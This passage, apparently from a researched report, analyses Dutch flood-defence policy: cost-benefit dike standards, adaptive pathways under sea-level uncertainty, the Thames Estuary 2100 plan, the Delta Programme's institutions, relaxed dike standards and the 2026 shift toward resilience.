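Van Dantzig and his colleague Kriens also tried to put a value on lives. According to Bos and Zwaneveld, they first considered the income a person would still earn minus what they would consume, which averaged €14,000 and was negative for the elderly and nearly all women. They then looked at the insured value of senior officials who travelled by air, about €45,000. At that value, the 1,800 lives lost in 1953 would have justified only three centimetres of extra dike height in the southwest. They rejected both figures and instead doubled the material damage, as a rough minimum to cover deaths, shock and lost heritage. In the polder example, this doubling raises the best dike height by 23 centimetres.

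Kind used a survey in which Dutch households chose between different levels of flood risk and cost. For example, if people would each pay €9 a year to cut their yearly chance of death from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, a million people would together pay €9 million to prevent nine deaths, or €1 million per death. The survey actually gave values of about €7 million for preventing a death, €100,000 for a serious injury and €2,500 for the distress of an evacuation. The Scheldt researchers used €1 million per death, though this made little difference because they expected shallow floods and few deaths.

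A sevenfold disagreement has only a modest effect on Dutch standards. Deaths, injuries and distress made up about 30% of the damage in Kind's study. Dividing that share by seven would reduce total damage by about 26% and turn a best standard of 1 in 4,000 into about 1 in 3,000. The effect would be smaller still on the rivers, where people usually have time to leave before a flood. The 2005 calculations left deaths out for that reason.

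The treatment of ruin matters more. A household that loses half of what it spends in a year suffers more than twice as much as one that loses a quarter, so Kind added a premium for large losses. If *L* is the share of its spending that a household loses after compensation, the harm in Kind's model is

((1 − L)^−3 − 1)/3.

Kind assumed that a flood would cost a household 50% of its spending and that the government would compensate three-quarters of that loss. The uncompensated loss, *L*, is then 12.5% and the harm is 16.4%, a difference of 3.9 percentage points. Dividing this difference by the original 50% gives a premium of 8%. If the government compensated only half the loss, the premium would be 41%. By the same formula, it would be about 367% without any compensation, and it would rise without limit as the loss approached 100% of the household's spending.

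The low premium therefore depends on compensation that the Dutch government had not promised. No law fixed how much it would pay after a flood, and Kind based the figure of 75% on what it had paid after smaller disasters. In the report on the study, Kind urged the government to accept responsibility for compensation if it used the results to set policy. Compensation is a form of resilience, so even this calculation for dikes relied on resilience.

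### Whether flexibility had a price

Supporters of river widening often say that it keeps more options open. The CPB's 2000 study gave the widening plans plus signs for flexible water management and dikes a minus sign, but it did not value either effect in money. The 2005 comparison of packages did not include flexibility among its benefits.

Eijgenraam estimated that if the water board followed the best plan and the climate then changed faster or slower than expected, the wrong forecast would add only about 1% to the total cost of building and flood damage. The board could correct the error by bringing the next dike raising forward or putting it off. This is a strong point in favour of dikes, since raising them in stages is itself a flexible policy. The 1% figure applies only to a plan that was sound to begin with, and a poor plan could make a wrong forecast much more expensive.

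The estimate covers when to raise a dike and by how much, but not the loss of land that people build on before it is needed for the river. The study from 2000 counted the cost of restricting the use of roughly 2,000 to 3,250 hectares, but put no euro value on being able to use that land for the river later. Broekx and colleagues saw an advantage in building several small projects over time and reassessing around 2050, but they also left that advantage out of their calculations.

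## How do flood planners decide when the hazard keeps changing and never ends?

Eijgenraam's estimate that a wrong climate forecast adds only about 1% to costs applies to dikes, which a water board can raise a few years earlier or later than planned. It is a poor guide to storm surge barriers, which last about a hundred years, are hard to enlarge, and which a government has to start planning decades ahead.

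The sea will also keep rising for centuries, even if the world stops emitting greenhouse gases. *Zeespiegelstijging en Nederland* (2026), the final report of the six-year government research programme Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging, describes how people were convinced the Netherlands was safe once the Delta Works were finished. According to the report, every generation can now expect to have to take another step, without knowing in advance how large it will be.

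### No agreed odds

Van Dantzig's formula gives one best dike height because the planner enters one figure for each unknown. Nobody can supply that figure for future sea level. Current scenarios range from a rise of a few decimetres by the end of the century to more than a metre. The rise depends heavily on how much carbon dioxide the world emits and how fast the Antarctic ice melts.

Researchers call this deep uncertainty. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* uses the term for decisions in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how much each outcome matters or how likely the possibilities are. A century of measurements supports at least a rough estimate of how high the Rhine is likely to peak in a given year, but there is no comparable record of collapsing ice sheets.

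Planning for the average forecast can produce a wall of the wrong height. If the sea is going to rise by either half a metre or 1.5 metres, a wall designed for one metre will be needlessly high in the first case and too low in the second. The Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging concludes that waiting for certainty is pointless. It expects some scenarios to look less likely in a few decades, but it expects the uncertainty to remain.

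### Starting from the point of failure

Planners can avoid part of this problem by asking how much change their present defences can take, instead of first predicting the climate and then working out its effects. Haasnoot (2012) credits this approach to Kwadijk and colleagues, who used it in 2010 to find "adaptation tipping points", where conditions have changed so much that the current policy no longer meets its goals.

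Researchers in the Dutch sea-level programme tested the country's defences against fixed rises of between half a metre and five metres, regardless of when they might occur. They chose fixed levels because climate scenarios change regularly, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026), a letter to parliament. A new scenario changes the date at which the sea is expected to reach a threshold, but not the threshold itself.

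| Rise in sea level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.4 m | IJmuiden, west of Amsterdam, needs pumps for all the surplus water it drains into the sea |
| 0.6 m | The storm surge barriers have to close more often |
| 0.8 to 1 m | The Afsluitdijk, the dam between the IJsselmeer and the sea, also needs pumps for all its drainage |
| 1 m | About 60% of the main defences, over 2,100 km, have to be higher and wider than in 2050 |
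| 3 m | The present approach to flood safety still works technically, at least up to this level |
| 5 m | Engineers could in principle still protect the low-lying areas, if the sea does not rise too fast |

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, built a planning method around such thresholds. Planners find the condition at which each measure would stop working, list the measures that could replace it, and find when those would fail too. This gives them several possible sequences of measures, or *adaptation pathways*, and they take the next step in a sequence only when a stated threshold approaches.

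Planners often draw the pathways like a metro map. Each line is a measure and ends where that measure stops working, and stations are where planners can switch to another line. They use the map to choose a first measure that leaves many later routes open, and write down which signals should make them prepare the next one. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, add "opportunity tipping points", which can give planners a reason to change course before anything has failed. The need to replace an old barrier could be one.

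At the mouth of the Rhine near Rotterdam, for example, the Maeslant barrier stays open for ships and closes in severe storms. When it wears out, the Dutch could build a stronger barrier, or they could dam the channel and pump the river into the sea. Either way they will need strong dikes, so strengthening them now rules out few options, while letting developers build up to the foot of the dikes would rule out several.

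The signal has to come well before the threshold, because the next measure takes time to prepare and build. If the sea rises at a steady rate, planners have to decide when it reaches

decision level = threshold − (rate of rise × lead time).

Suppose a barrier works until the sea has risen another 60 centimetres, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 15 centimetres during the work, so the government can wait to decide on a replacement until the sea has risen 45 centimetres, 90 years from now. At 15 millimetres a year, the sea will rise 45 centimetres during the work, so the government has to decide when it has risen 15 centimetres, ten years from now.

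If the trigger were fixed at 45 centimetres and the sea rose at the faster rate, the old barrier would become inadequate 20 years before the new one was ready. Planners therefore have to monitor how fast the sea is rising as well as how high it stands.

### Building in steps

A hypothetical estuary needs a new sea wall. Over the next century the sea there will rise by either 0.5 or 1.5 metres, and nobody knows how likely each is. A wall for the larger rise costs €1,000 million now. A wall for the smaller rise costs €500 million, but if the sea rises quickly, the authorities will have to enlarge it in 40 years for €800 million.

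Building twice would cost €1,300 million in total, but at a discount rate of 2%, the later €800 million has a present value of only €362 million. Building in steps therefore costs €862 million if the sea rises quickly and €500 million if it rises slowly. It is cheaper in both cases, so the authorities do not need to know how likely each one is.

Part of the saving comes from paying later, and part from not building the extension if it turns out to be unnecessary. Without discounting, only the second part remains. If *p* is the chance of the faster rise, building in steps then costs €(500 + 800*p*) million on average, which is less than €1,000 million as long as *p* is below 62.5%.

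The result depends on the authorities enlarging the wall in time and still having room to do so. If they are ten years late, and each year of delay adds an extra 1 in 100 chance of a flood that causes €10 billion of damage, the present value of the expected extra damage is €407 million. If houses now stand beside the wall, the extension might cost €2.5 billion.

| Plan | Cost if the sea rises slowly | Cost if the sea rises quickly |
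|---|---|---|
| Build for 1.5 metres now | €1,000 million | €1,000 million |
| Build in steps, on time | €500 million | €862 million |
| Build in steps, ten years late | €500 million | €1,204 million |
| Build in steps, with houses in the way | €500 million | €1,632 million |

If the sea rises quickly, a delay of about four years is enough to cancel the saving, while keeping the land free saves €770 million. If keeping it free costs €50 million today, it is worth doing whenever the chance of the faster rise is above about 6.5%. The authorities only need to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

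Building for the worst case is sometimes better. If the larger wall cost only €600 million, it would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of the faster rise was above 28%. This fits Eijgenraam's finding that fixed costs make a few large raisings cheaper than many small ones. Dutch engineers already compromise by designing each dike strengthening to last 50 to 100 years and bringing the next one forward if the water rises faster than expected.

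The CPB found a similar advantage when it examined six plans for the Afsluitdijk, a dam that by law had to withstand a water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 (Grevers, 2011, *A cost-effectiveness analysis to prepare the „Afsluitdijk‟ for the future*). Upgrading the dam in stages would be several hundred million euros cheaper than strengthening it all at once, and would still be amply safe. The study treated flexibility as a "real option", meaning that it put a value on being able to decide later, with better information.

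Grevers advised the government to combine the best parts of the six plans rather than adopt any one of them whole. The largest open question was whether the dam should keep draining surplus water into the sea at low tide or switch partly to pumps. A better choice could save a lot of money. The figures put a price on flexibility, which the comparisons of dikes and river widening had left out, but they are cost forecasts and do not show what staged work later saved.

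### The plan for the Thames

London has the best-known pathway plan. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, started the project in 2003, and the government approved the plan in 2012. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) reports that planners assumed a sea-level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but made sure they could adapt the plan to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. They also chose ten indicators to monitor, because flood risk in the estuary depends on more than the sea level.

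The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates, closes to protect London from very high tides. As the sea rises, it will have to close more often, which would eventually leave too little time for maintenance. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that raising the walls further up the river would let the agency leave the barrier open during somewhat higher tides. This would keep the barrier reliable for longer. For later years, the plan lists seven options for the estuary's defences.

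The Environment Agency reviews its indicators every five years and updates the plan at least every ten, according to *Aims and objectives*. *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* reports that the ten-year review, published in 2021, found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated in recent decades. Most defences were in good condition, but climate change was making them deteriorate faster. The agency also concluded that it needed to better understand the barrier's future closures.

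The first full update of the plan, in 2023, brought two deadlines forward. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the barrier is now 2050, 15 years earlier than before, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor is 2040 instead of 2050. The update kept all the options open. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* gives 2070 as the date when the chosen option should be in place, which leaves 30 years for design and construction.

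This is good evidence that a fixed review can make planners admit they have less time than they thought, but weaker evidence that the method protects London, because the hardest decision is still to come. The agency still monitors the estuary, and in August 2026 it added a summary of the 15-year review to its main page on the plan, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023).

### Who keeps the Dutch process going

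Zevenbergen, Rijke and colleagues (2015), in *Room for the River*, write that London's Thames plan inspired the Dutch Delta Programme's "adaptive delta management", in which planners link short-term works to long-term goals and value flexibility. They also explain why earlier attempts at adaptive management, mostly of rivers and ecosystems, had often failed. Some lacked stable funding for monitoring, and others lacked leadership or ran into institutional obstacles. Decision-makers were also reluctant to admit uncertainty.

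Dutch law deals with several of these weaknesses. A new Delta Act took effect in 2012, following advice from the second Delta Committee. It created a Delta Fund, a separate part of the national budget for flood safety and fresh water, and gave a permanent legal basis to the delta commissioner, a government official who leads the programme.

The commissioner proposes a new Delta Programme every year. The minister has to send it to both houses of parliament, and the cabinet has to state how it will take account of the commissioner's advice, according to a note on the 2026 edition by the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat. The cabinet may reject the advice, but it has to do so openly. The commissioner can therefore influence decisions but cannot order a dike or a barrier to be built.

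Every six years, the Delta Programme's partners review its main decisions and regional strategies to see whether these need to change. According to the programme's *The approach*, the results of the first review are in the 2021 programme and those of the second are in the 2027 programme, which came out in September 2026. Every twelve years, the water boards check whether each dike still meets its standard, and the government evaluates the standards themselves. In January 2025, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat sent parliament the results of the first evaluation of the 2017 standards.

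Between reviews, an expert group called the Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma looks for early signs that the programme's assumptions are becoming outdated. Its *Advies Signaalgroep 2024* (2024) reported five such signals. The group had also widened its work beyond the natural sciences and brought in the national institutes for social research and public health. This matters because a plan can also fail when people's habits change or they no longer accept the cost.

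Zevenbergen and colleagues conceded that there was not yet extensive evidence that adaptive management succeeds. Their admission is more credible because one of them worked on the delta commissioner's staff.

### After the Maeslant barrier

The Maeslant barrier will reach the end of its design life in 2070 or later, and the Eastern Scheldt barrier in 2080 or later. The ministry expects to replace both between 2070 and 2100, when the sea should be about 70 centimetres higher. It says that the barriers' age will determine when they are replaced, and that the rising sea is no reason to abandon the present system of barriers this century.

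The delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, sees more urgency. Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), a statement on the second six-yearly review, says that preparations for replacing the barrier have to start now because the climate is changing faster than expected. The two positions are compatible, since a government can start preparing long before it decides what to build. The Delta Works took 39 years from the Delta Act to the last barrier. If this replacement took as long, work would have to begin by 2031 to finish in 2070. A single barrier should take less time than a series of dams, but agreeing on one will also take years.

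If the new barrier opens in 2070 and lasts a hundred years, it will have to cope with the sea level of 2170. Engineers can predict roughly when the old barrier will wear out, but not how high the sea will be in 2170. The Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging expects the country to start preparing the second replacement in 100 to 150 years. The country could then choose separately for each estuary whether to leave it open, dam it or build another barrier.

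Planners face an earlier choice about the water level at which the barrier closes. If the level stays the same, the barrier will close more often as the sea rises, which wears it out and delays ships. If the government raises the level, the barrier may last longer, but the dikes behind it will have to be higher and homes outside the dikes will flood more often. Planners on the Thames face a similar choice. The Delta Programme reports that Rijkswaterstaat and the ministry have completed a study of which parts may first limit how well the barrier works. Planners have also worked out six alternatives for a sea level rise of more than two metres.

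Higher dikes have wider bases, so the second review recommends that governments keep land free for them. Deltaprogramma (2026) calls for reserving land along all the large waters, in addition to the reservations for river widening near places such as Ooij. In December 2024, public authorities agreed to recalculate the space next to the main dikes on a common basis. The ministry has also tested adaptive design in three dike projects, where engineers looked for ways to make the next strengthening easier.

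### Game changers

Pathways work best when change is gradual enough to monitor. Planners also worry about sudden changes that could make several measures inadequate at once. *Deltascenario's 2024* (2024), a set of scenarios from the Dutch water research institute Deltares, has a separate "what if" chapter for such cases. It covers a sharp acceleration of sea-level rise, extreme weather, upstream changes in land and water use, farm reform, and possible adaptation by citizens and companies.

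The second review includes a study, *Wat als* ("What if"), of how to prepare for potential game changers. Deltaprogramma (2026) lists it alongside an outlook to 2100. The Delta Programme has also drawn up a "development agenda" for large decisions that are not yet necessary or possible, including responses to extreme sea-level rise and to changes in the river system. Officials can be given the task, through such an agenda, of designing a response before an ice sheet collapses, although the agenda cannot predict when that will happen.

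The Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging argues that the Netherlands could act very quickly after the flood of 1953 and the high water of the 1990s because people had already developed the ideas. It therefore recommends that the country keep plans ready again, try out new solutions on a small scale, and this time take the large steps before a disaster.

The argument is fair for 1953, when engineers already had plans to close the sea inlets, but less convincing for the rivers. Designs for side channels existed well before the evacuation of 1995, yet the government didn't start building the main widening programme until twelve years after it.

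### Late signals and long delays

A planner who waits for a signal may see it too late. The Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging cites a 2022 paper by Keizer and colleagues whose title dates the acceleration of sea-level rise on the Dutch coast to the 1960s. Wind raises and lowers the North Sea from year to year, which hides the trend, and researchers at KNMI, the Dutch weather institute, had to develop a method to filter out its effect. The delay in finding the acceleration was more than half a century, longer than the 30 years London has allowed for replacing its defences. Better methods might have found it sooner, so future delays may be shorter.

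River floods are even harder, because estimates of the Rhine's 1-in-1,250 flow are so uncertain. If climate change increased that flow by 5%, hydrologists might need many decades of measurements to be sure. Few planners could sensibly wait that long before acting.

Defenders of pathways reasonably answer that planners can set the decision date well ahead and adjust it at each review, as London does with its 2040 deadline. The authorities also monitor causes, in addition to effects. KNMI is studying the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet and possible changes in the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, and this research could give some warning before the water rises at the Dutch coast.

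In the invented estuary, building in steps would cost less on average than building for the worst case, even if planners were always ten years late, unless the faster rise was more than 71% likely. But this comparison covers only average losses. Planners have good reason to act earlier than the averages alone would justify when one late decision could be ruinous.

The more political objection is that flexibility gives governments an excuse for delay. A minister can describe any postponed dike as keeping options open, and will be out of office by the time the threshold is reached. The cabinet's plan for the bed of the Waal is partly open to this objection, because it pays for a "no-regret" first phase and leaves most of the construction cost to later governments.

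Reviews, legal duties to respond and a separate fund make delay more visible and easier to challenge, but they do not prevent it. The Thames reviews are encouraging because the two deadlines that changed in that plan were both moved earlier. A better test will be whether ministers choose a successor to the barrier by 2040, because that choice will involve real spending and disruption.

Delay also causes problems for people outside water management. Before they make investments meant to last decades, the port of Rotterdam, shipping companies and builders want to know whether the river mouth will stay open. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat cites their need for clarity as a reason to prepare decisions early. Planners can therefore keep an option open for too long, even if the sea rises slowly.

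Small steps can also make a later change of direction harder. The Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging finds that continuing with the present defences is less complex than switching to another system, because the port, the farms and the shipping routes have adjusted to them. Switching will be at least as complex after another century of investment. The programme regards moving people to higher ground as a last resort that, on present knowledge, will not be necessary until well after 2200, and considers moving them earlier unwise. If people keep building on the low land until then, the generation that has to relocate will have far more to move.

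## Did the Netherlands move from prevention to resilience?

Dutch officials often describe their policy since the 1990s as a change from fighting water to living with it, and several researchers agree that the change was fundamental. Van Heezik, the historian of Dutch river policy, sees the return of a strategy that had lost favour by about 1850. Zevenbergen and colleagues treat Room for the River as a step towards adaptive management. Kaufmann and Wiering give reasons to think that less changed, since the water engineers kept their influence and answered the high water of 1995 with more dikes.

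These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People who see a new paradigm are mostly talking about methods, such as digging side channels and employing biologists at the water authorities, while people who see continuity are talking about the aim. River widening makes floods less likely, so a country could widen all its rivers and still rely entirely on prevention. If the aim had shifted to resilience, Dutch law would require measures that limit flood damage, and the government would fund them and be prepared to let some places flood.

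### The layers of Dutch flood policy

On paper, Dutch policy has included resilience since 2009, when the government adopted a scheme called *multi-layer safety*. It began with three layers and gained two more after the Limburg flood of July 2021. Robert Tieman, then water minister, listed all five for parliament in January 2026, in a letter from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat:

- Layer 0 is awareness, so that residents and businesses know the risk and act on it.
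- Layer 1 is prevention.
- Layer 2 is land-use planning that limits the damage from a flood.
- Layer 3 is crisis management, including preparation for a possible flood.
- Layer 4 is recovery, in which people rebuild a flooded area to cope better with the next extreme weather.

Tieman wrote that prevention "is and remains" the main pillar of flood policy. The other layers exist because nobody can rule out a flood.

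The law treats the layers differently. It sets a maximum probability of failure for each of 237 stretches of primary defence (the major dikes, dams and dunes), to be met by 2050. The first evaluation of those standards, by the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat in January 2025, did not cover multi-layer safety. For land-use planning, the Deltaprogramma still lists setting substantive goals and monitoring progress as work to be done.

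Members of parliament also asked how many planned housing sites were constrained by flood safety or water supply. The ministry replied, in *Vragen bij de kabinetsreactie op het Deltaprogramma 2026*, that it had no complete overview of planned sites. Local authorities may still consider flooding when they choose a site. But the government has no figure for houses in unsuitable locations comparable to its count of the kilometres of dike that fall short.

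### How the 2017 standards work

The standards start from the *basic protection level*, the goal that by 2050 nobody behind a primary dike faces more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death by flood. For any one place, that chance is roughly

flood probability × share of people who cannot get away × share of those people who die.

Suppose a flood would kill 1% of the people still in the area. If nobody can leave in time, the flood probability can be at most 1 in 1,000 a year. If 90% can leave or reach a dry refuge, it can be as high as 1 in 100. The basic protection level does not apply to land that is meant to take water, such as the river bed or the coast outside the primary defences.

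The law requires more than this where a flood could kill many people at once, do great economic damage or disable nationally important infrastructure. The standards also allow for growth in population and wealth up to 2050, which partly addresses Eijgenraam's objection that a fixed standard becomes too lax as potential losses grow.

Dutch law therefore treats evacuation as a reason to accept a weaker dike. If a region improves its evacuation, the next evaluation can relax the dike standard until the chance of death is back near the limit. Economists would call this efficient, since the country gets the same protection for less money. But it makes the layers partly substitutes for each other, although people often describe them as extra lines of defence.

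### A weaker standard for Schiermonnikoog

In January 2026 Tieman proposed to relax the standard for the dike on Schiermonnikoog, one of the Wadden Islands off the north coast, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The original standard was based on cautious assumptions about how many people could get away in time, but newer studies found enough places to shelter on the island. Under the new standard, most of the planned dike strengthening would be unnecessary.

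A flood probability of 1 in 1,000 a year means about a 5% chance of a flood over fifty years, and 1 in 100 a year means about 39%. These are the highest probabilities the law would allow, and the existing dike may be safer. Taking shelter would keep the islanders' chance of dying within the national norm but would not protect their houses, so the expected annual damage at the legal limit would be ten times as high.

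Local leaders wanted a separate standard for the islands. Tieman refused because he wanted one method for the whole country, but he promised that the state would help develop a broader safety strategy for each island. The water boards accepted the method but complained that the ministry had involved them late. They worried that residents would not understand the method, and they asked for investment in the other layers, since a dike can fail whatever its standard.

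The ministry mostly corrected an estimate when it weakened the standard, although the change looks like resilience replacing prevention because the ministry now counts on shelter where it used to count on a dike. The high ground and sturdy buildings were presumably there in 2017 too, and the weaker standard does not depend on anyone adding more.

All eleven changes Tieman proposed would loosen the standard for a stretch of dike. Two of the stretches are on the Waal in the Betuwe, where the limit would go from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000. That is close to the 1 in 2,700 that Kind's study found economically best for the Betuwe and its neighbours. The water board has just strengthened these dikes or is still doing so, and under the looser standard they would last longer before needing work again.

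The ministry's stated reason for all this was money. Tieman argued that strengthening a dike that doesn't need it takes funds from places where the work is urgent. On that reasoning, the looser standards are a way to decide where to spend limited prevention funds, and they are little evidence of whether the government still believes in prevention.

### 230 kilometres out of 1,400

About 1,400 kilometres of primary dike have to be stronger by 2050. In January 2026, after ten years of the joint programme between the state and the water boards, 230 kilometres met the standard, an average of 23 a year. At that pace, the water boards would finish in about 2077. Some acceleration is likely, because the early years of such a programme go largely into design and permits, but to finish on time the water boards would have to more than double their pace, to 49 kilometres a year.

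In January 2025 the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat estimated that the work would cost €14 billion to €23 billion up to 2050, at 2024 prices. About €12 billion was available, leaving a shortfall of €2 billion to €11 billion. The gap for 2030 to 2036 is about €2.5 billion, and the water boards have agreed to cover half of it. The state acknowledged its legal duty to contribute but left its half to the normal budget process. A year later Tieman reported that costs were rising faster than inflation.

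These figures fit a country that still wants prevention but has trouble paying for it on time. Nobody has proposed dropping the dike programme and spending its budget on raised houses. The cost per person is also modest, since even €23 billion spread over 25 years and 18 million people is about €50 each a year.

### The emergency storage areas

In 2002, a commission under David Luteijn advised the government to set aside land that it could flood on purpose if a river rose above the level its dikes could hold. In its report, *Gecontroleerd overstromen* ("Controlled flooding"), the commission chose the Ooijpolder, just upstream of Nijmegen, and the nearby Rijnstrangen for the Rhine. For the Meuse, it chose the area of the old Beerse Overlaat, which had not flooded regularly for sixty years.

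The idea was that a flood in a place the government chose would do less harm than a breach somewhere unknown. Residents would have warning and could leave, and the cities downstream would stay dry. Like the old spillways, the storage areas would have prevented floods for some people by causing them for others.

Storing the peak of a flood takes a lot of land. If the Rhine's flow exceeded 16,000 cubic metres a second by an average of 1,000 for three days, the excess water would come to about 260 million cubic metres, enough to cover 65 square kilometres to a depth of four metres. The operators also have to let the water in at the right time. If they do it too early, the polder is full before the peak arrives, and if they wait too long, a dike may already have broken.

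The economic case for the storage areas was weak because they would rarely be useful. The dikes were going to hold flows of up to 16,000 m³/s, and the chance of a higher flow was 1 in 1,250 per year. A rough extension of the figures from Parmet and colleagues puts the yearly chance of a flow above 18,000 m³/s at about 1 in 5,000. If the storage works up to that flow, it makes a difference only for floods that peak between 16,000 and 18,000 m³/s, which have a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,700.

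Suppose the storage then always prevents a flood that would have cost €10 billion, but does €1 billion of damage in the storage area. The average saving is €9 billion × 0.0006, or €5.4 million a year, which has a present value of €270 million at a 2% discount rate. If the operators prevent the flood only half the time but flood the storage area every time, the present value falls to €120 million, before subtracting the cost of inlets, new inner dikes and compensation.

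A dike can cover the same range of flows. In the invented polder used earlier to explain van Dantzig's rule, raising the dike by 46 centimetres costs €46 million and cuts the flood probability from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 5,000. This comparison understates the value of storage, because one storage area could protect several polders that would otherwise each need a higher dike. But a dike works without anyone having to time its use, and it causes no damage when it holds back a flood.

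Residents of the Ooijpolder formed the Hoogwaterplatform ("High Water Platform") and brought in their own experts to challenge the plan's technical basis. They had a strong argument that a flow far above 16,000 might not be able to reach the Netherlands because the river would flood Germany first, and regional governments shared this doubt. By the end of 2006 the cabinet had concluded that the emergency areas were not worth their cost and had given them up.

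### Why planned flooding was harder to accept than dikes

The economics alone could explain this outcome, so the storage areas are not clear evidence that the Dutch reject planned flooding on principle. A plan that saves little money and angers whole villages would fail in most countries. But the dispute also shows some differences between a storage area and a dike that would remain even if the plan saved more money.

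A dike programme spreads its cost over millions of taxpayers, while a storage area puts it on a few thousand people who know they will bear it. They would start to bear it at once, even if the government did not flood the polder for a thousand years, because a buyer would ask about flooding at the next house sale and a bank might ask when a farmer applied for a loan.

An official also has to order the gate opened. People can blame a dike breach in an extreme flood on the weather or a past failure to maintain the dike, but opening a gate is a decision to flood, and the families behind the gate can ask why the official chose them. People in Brabant had asked much the same about the Beerse Overlaat.

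Compensation might have helped, but no law fixed the amount, so residents had to weigh a sure loss of value against a promise that a future cabinet would treat them generously.

Farmers in the Overdiepse Polder moved onto mounds, which suggests that these obstacles are sometimes manageable, but few households were involved. The Ooijpolder had far too many residents to put on mounds, and they would have had to live for generations with a plan that might never be used. The high-water channel that the government is now considering near Ooij would lower the river for everyone around it, including the people of the polder, so it would burden them less than Luteijn's plan would have.

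### What the 2026 review concluded

The second six-yearly review of the Delta Programme, published in September 2026, used stronger language than any earlier official document. According to Deltaprogramma, continuing on the present course "is not an option", and the country has to go from fighting water to living with it. The new programme is headed *Van maakbaar naar weerbaar*, roughly "from engineered to resilient". When he presented the review, delta commissioner Co Verdaas said that technology alone would not be enough and that the changes would affect people's livelihoods.

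Verdaas also wants the Netherlands to spend far more on water. The country spends about 1% of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing, according to *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Dutch broadcaster NOS reported that spending has to rise to at least 2% of GDP. Even then, Verdaas said, the country will not be able to prevent all the damage from climate change.

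Most of the extra money would have to go to something other than river and sea dikes. The whole dike programme costs less than €1 billion a year, even at the top of its estimated range, and one year of the increase Verdaas wants would cover the largest possible shortfall up to 2050. NOS estimates that new pumps at IJmuiden alone would cost about €2 billion.

The damage people will have to accept is also mostly of a different kind from flooding by the Rhine or the North Sea. Verdaas told households to expect wet feet and flooded cellars after heavy rain. Salt water will reach farmland along the coast, and some farmers will have to grow different crops. Vulnerable places include the bulb fields behind the dunes and the sandy soils of the east and south.

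Deltaprogramma plans prevention for flood safety and resilience for fresh water and land use. Its flood safety measures are more dike strengthening, sand on the coast, preparations to replace the storm surge barriers, and land for future dikes. The plans for fresh water include larger reserves, more economical use and openness about expected shortages. Those for land use include regular stress tests and a national check that vital services can withstand both floods and extreme weather by 2050. That check is the clearest case of resilience to a dike breach, because a hospital that keeps its power during a flood limits the harm whatever caused the flood.

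Deltaprogramma describes the new approach as something the country will do alongside fighting high water. By its own account, the review adds resilience to prevention, mainly for hazards such as cloudbursts and dry summers. Prevention was never very strong there because dikes don't protect against them.

This division is easy to miss because the word "water" covers all of it. In the summer of 2026, drought became the main subject of Dutch water politics. The Rhine was at its lowest in 80 years, as Gore-Langton reports, and the government declared an official shortage. Nieuws.nl's *Dijkgraven willen meer investeringen in beschikbaarheid zoetwater* (2026) reports that the heads of twelve water boards then called for more investment and firmer direction on fresh water. A politician who talks about living with water in such a year may not mean floods.

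### The cabinet's response so far

The cabinet's main spending decisions since the review have favoured upkeep. *Prioritering en perspectief Mobiliteits- en Deltafonds* (2026), a letter of 16 October from Vincent Karremans, the present water minister, opens with the bridges, locks and flood defences that the country built from the 1950s to the 1970s, whose steel and concrete now need renewal. From 2033, the letter removes the money for restoring nature in the large waters. The MP Kostić asked about this cut and about the roughly €567 million that would go to concrete structures. In *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering* (2026), Karremans replied that it had been clear for years that upkeep needed much more money.

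Later that month the lower house debated the infrastructure budget. The cabinet had stopped many new projects across infrastructure in general, including roads and railways, so that maintenance could continue, according to Dagblad010's *Karremans looft ingenieurs waterwerken, oppositie wil plannen* (2026). When an MP asked whether studies for new projects could go on even with little money to build them, Karremans said he did not want to get stuck in yet more planning. He also pointed out that the coalition agreement had already added billions.

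Putting maintenance first is defensible, since a barrier that fails to close protects nobody. But it fits badly with the review's advice that the government prepare decades ahead for decisions it cannot take yet, because that preparation consists of making plans. The province of Groningen noticed a similar tension in the September budget. It observed that the cabinet considers flood safety very important but that there would be less money in the longer term, as Groninger Krant's *Reactie provincie Groningen op de Miljoenennota 2027* (2026) reports.

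An earlier cabinet had promised a study of how to pay for the long-term work. In January 2026 the ministry could not yet tell parliament when that study would start.

The cabinet has acted on some of the review's advice. It named new land to keep free for the rivers in December, and it had already chosen a plan for the sinking bed of the Waal in July. Both measures mainly concern the rivers, and neither prepares people for a dike breach. Karremans's November letter to parliament, *Verzamelbrief Water* (2026), opens with "Our fight against the water is changing" and then describes the drought, which could last for another few months or more than a year. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbrief Water t.b.v. het Commissiedebat Water op 25 juni 2026* (2026) had said in June, before the review, that flood safety remained as important as ever.

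Three ministers have held the post since January 2025, and the 2050 target for the dikes has so far remained in place under all of them. Judging by the law and the budget, the Netherlands has widened its methods of prevention and added resilience alongside them. People who describe a new paradigm are right that engineers now share decisions with ecologists, municipalities and farmers, but they overstate the change if they mean that the country is now willing to let its major dikes fail.

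### Limburg and the line between flood and nuisance

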